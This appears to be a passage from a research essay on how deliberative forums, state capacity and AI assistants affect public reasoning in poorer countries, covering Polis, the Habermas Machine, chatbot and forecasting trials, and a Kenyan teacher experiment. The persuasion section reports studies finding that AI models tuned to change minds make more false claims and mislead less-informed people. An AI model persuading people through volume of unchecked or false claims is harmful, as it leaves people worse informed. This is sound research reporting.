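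Getting citizens to speak and getting officials to answer them turned out to be separate problems. Reserving council posts for women made little difference to whether female villagers spoke, but it made officials more likely to give them a relevant answer. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy found the reverse for a state programme in Tamil Nadu that organised women into groups. Women in villages with the programme attended more often and spoke for longer, but there was no evidence that they steered the discussion or got relevant answers any more than women elsewhere. Training people to speak may therefore not be enough when officials have no reason to reply.

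*Oral Democracy*, a book by the sociologist Paromita Sanyal and the economist Vijayendra Rao, compares nearly 300 village assemblies across four southern Indian states. Many of the villages had belonged to the same region until India redrew its state borders in 1956, so they shared a language and a history but had since lived under different state governments. Sanyal and Rao conclude that a state's policy strongly affects how well people deliberate, and that assemblies can give poor and illiterate villagers a real voice where the government supports them. Literacy still helps, for instance in checking a budget or a list of people entitled to benefits that an official reads out. A government can partly make up for low literacy by having officials explain the figures aloud, but villagers have no easy remedy when officials do not attend.

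The comparison across borders is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the states have differed in many ways since 1956 besides their treatment of village assemblies.

### What officials did with the results

Organisers of deliberative polls try to secure a government response by involving officials from the start. In Uganda, district officials had been merging clinics and schools into fewer, better ones. Participants wanted clinics and schools close to home, because a sick person or a young girl cannot safely walk far. According to Fishkin and colleagues, officials were receptive to the argument. In Tamale, the presiding member of the city assembly sat on the advisory committee and promised to work on the participants' priorities. His successor, from a rival party, said money could be set aside once the plans were in the annual budget.

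Both men may have meant it, but a promise to the organisers of a forum is easy to make. Chen could not obtain the assembly's policy documents, so her evidence for an effect on policy is the same two statements and some local news coverage. Nobody has shown that Tamale built any toilets or water tanks because of the poll.

Sandefur and colleagues tested responsiveness a little more directly. They surveyed 124 officials, academics and other members of the elite in Dar es Salaam, and showed about half, chosen at random, what citizens had said. This detectably changed the elite's answers on three of eight questions, and on one of these, whether Tanzania should borrow against its gas, the elite moved further from the citizens. The sample was small and many of those invited never replied, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. It also measured only opinions, and officials who agree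 with the public may still not act.

*Lessons from deliberative democracy in Africa*, by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), describes a smaller success in Malawi, where a citizens' jury considered the funds that the central government sends to constituencies. After learning how the money worked, some people went to the district office to ask for the budget, and the office gave it to them. The request may have succeeded because it was modest and one official could grant it.

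### The trial that failed in Karnataka

The most instructive test of state responsiveness is a failed programme in the south Indian state of Karnataka. *The Anatomy of Failure* (Rao, Ananthpur and Malik, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the programme, in which facilitators went to villages to teach people about their rights as citizens and help them plan what their local council should do. The researchers surveyed households and village facilities in 200 villages, some with the programme and some without, before and after it ran.

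Villages with and without the programme both improved considerably on many measures of participation and local government, and the researchers could not detect any difference between the two groups. A study following only the villages with the programme would have reported a success. The African polls without control groups are less exposed to this error because they covered days rather than years, but the result is a good reason to be wary of every before-and-after comparison in this field.

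Researchers also spent four years observing a tenth of the villages, and their ethnography explains much of the failure. The facilitators varied in skill and commitment. Higher levels of government gave them little support, so a village could draw up a plan that officials above it had no obligation to read. The meetings also did little to change the inequalities of caste, wealth and sex that already determined who was heard.

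These obstacles lay mostly in delivery and response. Only the last has much to do with the villagers themselves, and it is not a lack of schooling. The observers worked in too few villages to measure how much each obstacle contributed, and they interpreted what they saw knowing that the programme had been tried. Still, their account is consistent with what Sanyal and Rao found across state borders.

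The Karnataka trial took place under one state government, so it cannot establish that deliberation complements state capacity once that capacity passes a threshold. To test this, researchers would have to vary how far officials support the programme, preferably at random. For example, the district could guarantee funding for the first item on the plan in half the villages that make one.

### A law in Mongolia and volunteers in Taiwan

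Mongolia tried to use the law to make the state respond to public deliberation. Since 2017, its parliament has had to hold a deliberative poll before it amends the constitution. In April of that year, 669 randomly chosen citizens met for two days in the capital. Support for adding a second chamber to parliament fell sharply during the discussions, and parliament did not add one when it amended the constitution in 2019. The poll seems to have influenced legislators, though they had their own reasons to oppose a rival chamber. The law does not require them to follow the poll's results, and they took more than two years to act.

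Mongolia is much poorer than the rich democracies where most such forums take place, but nearly all its adults can read. We can therefore learn something from its experience about how to make officials listen, but little about deliberation among people without schooling.

Taiwan's vTaiwan process for public discussion of new laws relied on goodwill. It began in 2014, when a government minister invited volunteer programmers to design it. It combined online discussion with broadcast meetings at which officials and interested parties responded to what people had said. Its best-known case concerned Uber in 2015. Taxi drivers, passengers and the company disagreed about whether to allow the service, but participants broadly agreed that drivers should have insurance and a proper licence. The government used these points in the rules for app-based taxis it adopted the next year.

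By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and a widely repeated count is that about four-fifths of them led to some government action. But ministries chose whether to bring a question to it and whether to accept the answer. Critics called it a tiger without teeth, and it became much less active after its early successes. (Taiwan's wider development is a longer story, in which vTaiwan is only one part.)

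These cases suggest that neither legal requirements nor officials' goodwill is reliable. A law can guarantee that a forum takes place even after the politicians who favoured it have left office, but it cannot make anyone take the result seriously. Officials who support a forum can act on its results quickly, but that support is lost when they leave.

### How Polis finds agreement

vTaiwan's online discussions used Polis, an open-source program that removes much of what makes debate difficult. Participants write short statements, and others respond to each with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to one another, so there are no quarrels to win and no need for skill in argument.

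The program represents each person as a row of numbers, with +1 for every agreement, −1 for every disagreement and 0 for every pass. It finds the two directions along which the rows differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, so that people who voted alike are close together. It then divides the people on the map into groups. To find statements that every group tends to accept, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees.

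Suppose 95% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group accepts scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so it ranks well above the first. As with Community Notes on X, a large group cannot outvote a small one, but a statement that all groups accept can still be false.

Polis requires less skill at arguing, but participants must be able to read, have a phone or computer, hear about the discussion, and care enough to join. A deliberative poll recruits people who would never have volunteered, which an open website does not do. A third of the participants in the Tamale deliberative poll could not have used Polis without help.

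### A machine that drafts the group's statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that does work that would otherwise need a mediator. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, which the system uses to draft and select a revised statement in the same way.

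The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. The results were similar in an online assembly whose members resembled the British population.

The machine was preferred only 56% of the time, and the human mediators were not professionals. A trained moderator might have done better, but trained moderators are scarce, and in Karnataka their uneven quality was part of the problem. A program that mediates about as well as an ordinary person, consistently in every village, could help a good deal there.

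However, the British participants typed their opinions in English. People who cannot read would need to speak to the system and hear its statements aloud. In Tamale they would need to do this in Dagbani, which is technically much harder than working in English. They would also lose some of what the African polls offered, because the system looks for wording that a group can accept and does not check facts or bring in an expert who can say how cholera spreads. If everyone in a group holds the same false belief, the system may produce a clear statement of that belief.

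There is little evidence from poorer countries. In December 2022, several hundred people in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa joined online deliberative polls about harassment in virtual worlds, moderated by software instead of people. The polls showed that such events are possible, at least among people with internet access. There seems to be no published randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 of an AI mediator in a poorer country.

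Tamale would be a good place for an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign some groups a trained moderator and others a spoken AI mediator, and give both the same video and experts. They could also choose some of the city's districts at random and have the assembly promise those districts a written answer and a small budget for their first choice. If the AI groups learned as much as the others, a shortage of moderators would matter less. If toilets and water tanks appeared only in the districts promised a budget, cheaper discussion would not have solved the larger problem of getting the government to act.

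## Do AI assistants make up for weak skills or reward strong ones?

Most people who consult an AI system about public questions probably do so alone, with a general chatbot. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the United Kingdom for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, and estimate that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. Because a chatbot needs no moderator or advisory committee, it could reach many people who will never take part in a deliberative forum.

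An AI epistemic aid is an AI system that people use to check claims, explain evidence, forecast events or find agreement. One view is that these aids substitute for skill. A chatbot can explain a vaccine trial in plain words to someone who left school at 12, and answer as many follow-up questions as she likes. Another view is that they complement skill. Chatbots give vague answers to vague questions and sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, so the people who gain most may be those who ask precisely and can spot mistakes. Researchers have found examples of both effects.

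### What Forethought proposed

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, described five possible aids in *Design Sketches* (2025). The table lists what each would need. Forethought identified some of these needs, and the others follow from how the tools would work.

| Tool | What it would do | What users would need | What institutions would need to supply |
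|---|---|---|---|
| Context notes on any web page | Show a short note beside a misleading claim | Trust in good notes and distrust of bad ones | Browsers or platforms that display notes, and sources to cite |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Underline persuasive but misleading sentences and misused citations | Enough interest to read the explanation | Access to the cited works, and money for each page |
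| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on past claims, predictions and promises | Willingness to look at the scores | Records of what they said, and protection from lawsuits |
| Tests of AI systems' honesty | Rank AI systems on bias, flattery and overconfidence | Little, if journalists and developers read the rankings | Independent testers, and developers who respond |
| Provenance tracing | Trace a claim back to its original evidence | Patience to follow the trail | Published data and citations |

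Forethought considers these tools largely feasible and expects getting people to use them to be harder than building them. It estimates that an AI-written context note might cost between 1 and 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting costs more. Running five checks on every sentence in an hour's reading uses about 3 million tokens (the fragments of text for which AI companies charge), which costs at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Publishers could spread that cost over the many readers of a popular English article, but not over the few readers of a page in a language with few speakers.

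Forethought concedes that most people won't care enough to seek the tools out. If only keen readers install them, they won't reach the people who need them most, just as the campaign to teach Cincinnati about the United Nations didn't. Forethought suggests building the tools into platforms that people already use, or giving them to experts whose work helps everyone else. Both approaches require less effort from the public but more from platform companies and experts.

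These are sketches, so the evidence on who gains has to come from the assistants that people already use.

### A business adviser in Kenya

The clearest case of AI rewarding the strong comes from a 2023 field experiment. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe giving some small business owners in Kenya an adviser built on GPT-4. Owners sent it questions over WhatsApp. One coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse customers who wanted credit.

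The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly beforehand did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. When Otis and colleagues correct for multiple tests in their appendix, the evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

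The comparison group received business guides from the International Labour Organization, so the weaker owners did worse than similar owners who had a printed guide, but not necessarily worse than they would have done with no help.

"Weak" here means that an owner's business had low revenue and profit. Only 10% of the 640 owners had never been to college, and more than a third already used ChatGPT at least once a week. These regular users did not gain detectably more than the others, so practice with chatbots does not seem to explain who gained more.

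Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it, according to the researchers. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could lose money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their circumstances.

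Choosing advice well can matter more than having access to it, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and the other half would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6% on average, while one who does so only 40% of the time loses 2%. Giving both owners the same advice therefore widens the gap between them by 8 percentage points. A better model can make good judgment less important without improving anyone's judgment. If its bad suggestions lowered profits by only 1%, the first owner would gain 7.8% and the second 3.4%, widening the gap by 4.4 points.

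This explanation of the Kenyan result is not settled. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. They now report that differences in the questions do not seem to explain the result. The experiment also did not assign owners to good or bad advice, so those who chose well may have differed in other ways.

Business results are only indirect evidence about public reasoning. A business owner who follows bad advice loses money, so she has a reason to choose carefully. Someone who believes a false rumour about a minister usually loses nothing, and may enjoy believing it. On the other hand, someone who asks whether a rumour is true may need only one correct answer, and does not have to choose a plan and carry it out as an owner does.

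### A task the assistant can finish

A study of a task that the assistant could largely do itself found the opposite result. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply diagnosing it and proposing a solution. The researchers randomly selected who could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

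The table gives scores in standard deviations (SD), counting the less educated group without AI as zero.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. On this task, having the assistant mattered more than education, because less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. In the chat logs, both groups got a great deal of help, but more educated people wrote more detailed requests and organised the work somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

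Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not, so they had retained some understanding. They still scored 0.20 SD below more educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked at the problem.

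That test came minutes later, so it cannot rule out harm that develops more slowly. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that people may lose skills if they hand more and more of their thinking to AI. Cruces and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who had used AI to avoid effort then did worse without it. If such losses accumulate, an assistant that makes up for weak skills could also weaken them further over time.

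Several differences between the trials could explain why AI helped less skilled people in Argentina and harmed them in Kenya. In the Argentine task, the documents contained what the assistant needed to draft a reply. In Kenya, the AI adviser had only the information a business owner typed, and the owner then had to make changes to a real business. The Argentine trial also used a newer model, GPT-4.1, and the two teams measured skill differently. Even the "less educated" Argentines had finished high school, and all participants in that trial needed a personal computer, so its result may not extend to people who read with difficulty.

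Most other studies of AI at work had similar results to the Argentine one. Cruces and colleagues list trials with consultants, customer support staff and software developers in which less skilled or less experienced people gained most. They also list exceptions. The one closest to public reasoning is a university debating competition in which AI helped the stronger debaters more. Debaters, like the Kenyan shopkeepers, have to decide which of the AI's many suggestions will work.

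These comparisons are between people in one place, and comparisons between places may show a different pattern. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found that the number of new firms rose after ChatGPT's release, mainly in regions with more AI-related skills. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for all of the rise, so AI appears to have helped less experienced people in more capable regions. If public reasoning works the same way, a chatbot could narrow the gap between citizens of the same country but widen the gap between countries.

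### Forecasts, where the answer arrives later

Forecasting is closer to public reasoning than running a shop is, because people have to weigh evidence about the world, and they can later check who was right. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some got an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo that was instructed to reason like a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting). Others got the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The comparison group got an older, weaker model that was not supposed to forecast.

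Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved people's accuracy, by 24% to 28%. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad one helped about as much as the good one. Much of this similarity is due to one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people's answers to it were wrong by an enormous factor, and the bad assistant happened to encourage higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but Schoenegger and colleagues excluded it only after seeing the results. They suspect that discussing numbers with any capable model makes people think harder.

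The researchers had expected less skilled forecasters to gain more, but found no difference in benefit between the skilled and unskilled halves of the sample. This is weaker evidence of equal benefit than it seems. The assistant reduced the error score by 0.21 on average, and the estimated difference in benefit between the halves has a standard error of 0.06. The trial could therefore have missed a difference of about 0.12, which is more than half of the average benefit. The researchers also measured skill with only a few short questions, and the half rated as skilled did not do significantly better on the main questions without the good assistant. Because the skill test barely identified good forecasters, the comparison can hardly show whether they gain more.

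Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, looked more closely at how people used the advice. In her pilot study, 77 people in Berkeley, California, forecast events that a betting market was also predicting between November 2025 and January 2026. She scored each forecast by its squared error:

error = 100 × (forecast probability − outcome)²

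The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7 on average. The four models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 5.5 on their own.

Of the 42 people with AI, 24 mostly adopted its answer and scored 10.4. Nine questioned it and supplied considerations it might have missed, and they scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. The other nine used it to confirm what they already thought and scored 31.7, which is worse than they would have done by answering 50% every time.

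Ming found that intelligence predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among people with it, whereas the ability to take another's perspective predicted accuracy in both groups. If these patterns hold, AI may substitute for intelligence while rewarding open-mindedness. But the correlation between intelligence scores and error was about −0.45 without AI and −0.10 with it, and in samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, so the styles may not have caused the results. People also worked in teams of three and probably influenced their teammates. She rightly presents the study as a reason to run a larger one.

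The idea that people misuse AI to confirm what they already believe fits the earlier trial in Bihar, where party supporters used an hour's training selectively. A more capable assistant would help weak readers, but not necessarily people who want confirmation.

The other findings may not hold for newer models, because GPT-4 Turbo is now almost three years old. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports no detectable difference in accuracy between its AI system and superforecasters on one standard test, but *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a public tournament in which expert humans still did clearly better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested later models, up to GPT-6 Astra, on predicting the results of economic experiments. More capable models seemed to predict better, though few of the experiments were recent enough to test the newest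 ones fairly.

Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess. For about ten years, a person could improve on a chess computer's play, but then computers became so strong that people had nothing useful to add. If forecasting goes the same way, most people should accept the AI's answer, and skill at choosing among answers will matter less. That would favour unskilled users, provided they accept the AI's answers.

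If people copied the mistakes of AI assistants, their errors would also become more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that AI mistakes had spread into people's predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found none. But those forecasters are experienced and care about accuracy, so the wider public might copy errors more readily.

### Do chatbots make beliefs more accurate?

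Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised trials on political knowledge, in which a total of 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Using a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost exactly as much as using a search engine did. This held across the models tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it also held for all four issues, even when researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive.

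Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

A chatbot that only matches Google is less useful in countries where most people can already search the web. In the Lahore trial of media literacy videos, fewer women than men knew how to search for something online. A woman who doesn't know how might gain more from a chatbot that accepts an ordinary question and gives one answer in plain language. The British and American averages cannot show whether she would gain more, or whether the benefit depends on schooling.

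There is a little evidence that AI assistants both make up for weak skills and reward strong ones. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot built to help voters compare parties. Daily users of chatbots had more than twice the odds of reporting greater learning, compared with people who rarely used them, which suggests that practice helps. But people with fairly low confidence in their grasp of politics also had more than twice the odds, compared with the most confident. Both findings rely on people's own reports of how much they learned.

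Chatbots can also correct firmly held beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not rebounded two months later. The effect appeared even among people to whom the theory was very important. In a later experiment involving some of the same researchers, the dialogues still worked when participants thought they were talking to a person.

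The likely reason is that the model could respond to whatever evidence each person gave, which no printed fact-check can do. In that respect, it supplies knowledge the user lacks. But the participants had to write out their reasons and read several long replies. The experiments don't show whether the method would work for people with little schooling in rural India or Uganda, especially if the theory concerned local politics and the model had little information about it.

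Wrong or uncertain answers from AI assistants can make people's judgments less accurate. In 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not on average make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

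Current models make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, which is very old, but people might also check them less as a result. If a person catches none of a model's errors, using it helps her when it is more accurate than she is and harms her when it is less accurate. For people with weak skills, the model's accuracy therefore matters more than any advice on using it carefully.

### Whose language does the assistant speak?

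An AI assistant's accuracy varies with the user's language. In 2025, OpenAI published GPT-5's results on exam questions that people had translated into 14 languages, including Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. The model answered about 90% correctly in languages such as French and Arabic, but only about 80% in Yoruba. Yoruba is one of the larger African languages, so the model may do worse in smaller ones. The questions also tested general knowledge, so the results don't show how well the model answers questions about Nigerian affairs.

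Suppose a woman judges 60% of rumours correctly on her own, and always accepts the chatbot's verdict when she asks. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in her own language, asking in English raises her accuracy by 25 percentage points, while asking in her own language lowers it by 5. The chatbot therefore makes up for weak skills only if she can use it in English. A neighbour whose schooling taught her to read both languages can ask in English, so she still has an advantage.

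Access is uneven too. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in the Global South, and that the gap was growing. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's communications agency, estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Better models cannot remove this barrier for the more than three-quarters of people in the poorest countries who are offline.

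The price may be manageable for people with internet access. Holtz estimates that the Kenyan adviser, once built, cost only a few dollars per participant, and it ran on WhatsApp, which many people already had. He suggests adding human coaches to help people choose which advice to follow. That might protect weaker users, but somebody would have to find and pay the coaches, as the team in Bihar had to find teachers.

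Newer models will probably narrow the language gap faster than the connection gap. But a model that scores well on written exams in a language may still perform poorly in its spoken dialects, which matters most to people who cannot read.

### Persuasion without a preference for truth

AI systems have become better at changing minds than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people, mostly on British policy questions. The human persuaders included random members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

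A written conversation with a debater moved people 8.3 percentage points towards the debater's position. AI models, including ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved people 4.6 points more than debaters did. Coaching debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but the AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to send messages of human length at human speed.

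The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People did not find persuaders who made more false claims noticeably more dishonest, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

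Persuasive AI can therefore move people away from the truth as easily as towards it. The conspiracy dialogues worked because the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to argue against false theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reported earlier British experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models, found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. An operator who rewards a system only for changing minds may unintentionally make it produce more falsehoods.

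AI's persuasive advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. The least informed may therefore gain most from a system designed to be accurate and be misled most by one that isn't. The difference between the groups is modest, and all the participants were taking online surveys in a rich country.

AI's effect on people's views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. A single conversation may do little lasting good or harm, but many people now talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has yet measured how hundreds of conversations affect a person's beliefs.

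People cannot reliably screen out false claims, so the accuracy of what AI assistants tell them depends on the companies that train the assistants and on whoever deploys them. In a country with several good assistants and a free press, people can compare answers and journalists can expose an assistant that misleads. Where only one assistant works well in the local language, its operator has far more influence over what people believe. If that operator is a ruling party that already controls the television news, the assistant may explain things very well and still leave its users worse informed.

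## How much of the limit lies in delivery and institutions, not in the public?

A course, a forum or an AI assistant meant to improve public reasoning can fail because people cannot use what it offers, because it never properly reaches them, or because officials ignore what people learn from it. Someone who sees only the average result cannot tell which of these happened, and may blame the public for a failure of delivery or institutions.

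In an invented example, a charity teaches villagers to notice and complain when their clinic has not received the medicines the government paid for. It does this in 100 villages in each of three districts, but only five clinics in each district improve as a result.

| | Villages where the sessions took place | Villages where most people learned to spot a shortage | Villages that complained | Clinics that improved |
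|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 95 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| District B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| District C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 5 |

District A needs a simpler or longer course, because people didn't understand the lessons. District B needs trainers who show up. In District C, the villagers learned the lesson and complained, but the district office mostly ignored them, so more teaching would waste money. A researcher who looked only at the last column would see the same failure in all three districts. If she also knew that the districts were poor, she might well conclude that their people had too little schooling to benefit.

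To find out how much delivery matters by itself, researchers have to keep the people and the programme the same and change only who runs it, as a team in Kenya did.

### One reform under two managers

The Kenyan experiment concerned ordinary schooling, and its pupils took tests in English and mathematics. It did not test public reasoning, such as judging a rumour, so it is relevant here only as evidence about delivery.

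In 2009, the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for schools to hire extra teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service. These teachers cost much less than civil servants, and schools could replace any who did badly, which was supposed to make the teachers work harder. Earlier trials of contract teachers in Kenya and India had raised pupils' scores.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 crowded government primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. Schools in one group each got a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, those in another each got one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and those in the third got none. The ministry and the charity offered the same contracts, required the same qualifications and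 started in June 2010. The same examiners tested pupils in all three groups before the programme and again in October 2011.

After adjusting for each school's earlier scores, Bold and colleagues estimate that the charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations and the ministry's teachers by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Without the adjustment for starting scores, the estimates are nearly the same, at 0.15 SD for the charity and 0.12 SD for the ministry. The ministry's schools started about 0.14 SD ahead of the schools with no extra teacher and finished about 0.12 SD ahead, so their pupils made no more progress than the others. The researchers found no fault in the random draw or the tests and concluded that the head start was luck. If so, adjusting for it is right. But the adjusted difference between the charity and the ministry is 0.16 SD with a standard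 error of 0.095, which could still be chance, so a second experiment would be valuable.

If the difference is real, the pupils' abilities cannot explain it, because managers were assigned to schools at random. A researcher who studied only the ministry's schools might have concluded that contract teachers do not help Kenyan children.

### What went wrong at the ministry

The ministry's teachers were not measurably worse than the charity's. The ministry and the charity each filled the post at some point in nearly nine schools out of ten, and more of the ministry's teachers had post-secondary education. Two-thirds of the ministry's teachers were friends or relatives of a colleague or a member of the school's management committee, compared with 37% of the charity's, which suggests favouritism. However, pupils of teachers with such connections did no worse.

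The ministry managed its teachers less well than the charity did. It paid their salaries three months late on average, while the charity paid two months late. Each extra month of delay was associated with test scores about 0.06 standard deviations lower, roughly a third of the gap between the two managers. Supervisors also visited fewer of the ministry's schools, though the researchers could not establish that this affected learning.

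Politics seems to have done more damage. In October 2010, long before the experiment ended, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those working for the ministry may have expected that it would, which would have given them less reason to impress their schools. Among the ministry's teachers, 38% said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's teachers.

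Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to this dispute, because the gap was about half as large where teachers had no contact with the union or with the 18,000 new recruits. This is only a correlation, since schools with such contact may have differed in other ways.

A charity's pilot would probably not have revealed the problem, because a few dozen low-paid teachers don't threaten anyone's job. Media literacy courses may have a similar problem. The course in Bihar avoided politics and reached only a small part of the state. A compulsory national course that taught every pupil to question official statements would face far more opposition.

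The ministry might have succeeded under different conditions. The researchers randomly varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee was trained to supervise them. Where the ministry hired teachers centrally, paid the higher salary and had the committee trained, scores rose by 0.53 SD. That figure is very uncertain because only four schools had this combination, but the committee training seems to have helped, and the national programme left it out. Bold and colleagues warn against concluding that charities generally outperform governments, and mention that Kenya's government successfully ran a national deworming campaign for children. But a media literacy course is more like a year of teaching than like handing out pills, which is much easier to supervise.

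### Copying the form of a working organisation

Some governments have spent decades reforming their schools, courts and budgets without making them work much better. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) try to explain how this can go on for so long. An organisation needs other people to accept it as legitimate. It can earn their acceptance by doing its job well, or it can adopt the laws, job titles and buildings of organisations that do. Pritchett and his colleagues call the second approach "isomorphic mimicry", a term from the sociology of organisations for copying the form of something without its function. Foreign donors encourage it because they can count training sessions and new laws by the end of the year, whereas better teaching is slow and hard to see.

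In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a modern courthouse and jail for millions of dollars. The court sat twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited. In India, surveyors in the 1990s found 48% of teachers absent from rural schools in the states they visited. The government then spent heavily on buildings, recruitment and training. When the surveyors returned in 2008, they found better buildings and more pupils, but 48% of teachers were still absent, though Pritchett and colleagues call the 2008 figure very preliminary.

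The other half of their account is "premature load bearing", which means giving an organisation tasks that are too complex, too soon. When it fails, reformers tend to write a better policy, train the staff or spend more money, none of which makes the task simpler. They may instead protect their own project by building a separate system around it. The project then succeeds, but with more money and skilled staff than could be supplied across the whole country, so the ordinary service never improves.

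This describes the Bihar course well. Its organisers hired their own teachers and worked around the public schools, so they showed that the pupils could learn without testing whether the schools could teach them.

The theory is plausible but hard to test. Pritchett and colleagues illustrate it mostly with failures. Successful governments also copy one another, so copying alone does not predict failure. The Kenyan experiment fits the theory in part, because identical contracts produced different results under different managers. But if the union dispute caused half of the gap, that half came from a conflict of interests rather than from copying.

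They also calculate that the 15 weakest states, at their average pace since independence, would need 672 years to match Singapore's administrative capability. This estimate extends a straight line through expert ratings, and states could improve faster or slower than that. Still, waiting for a capable ministry before starting a programme may mean a long delay.

### How a national curriculum could fail

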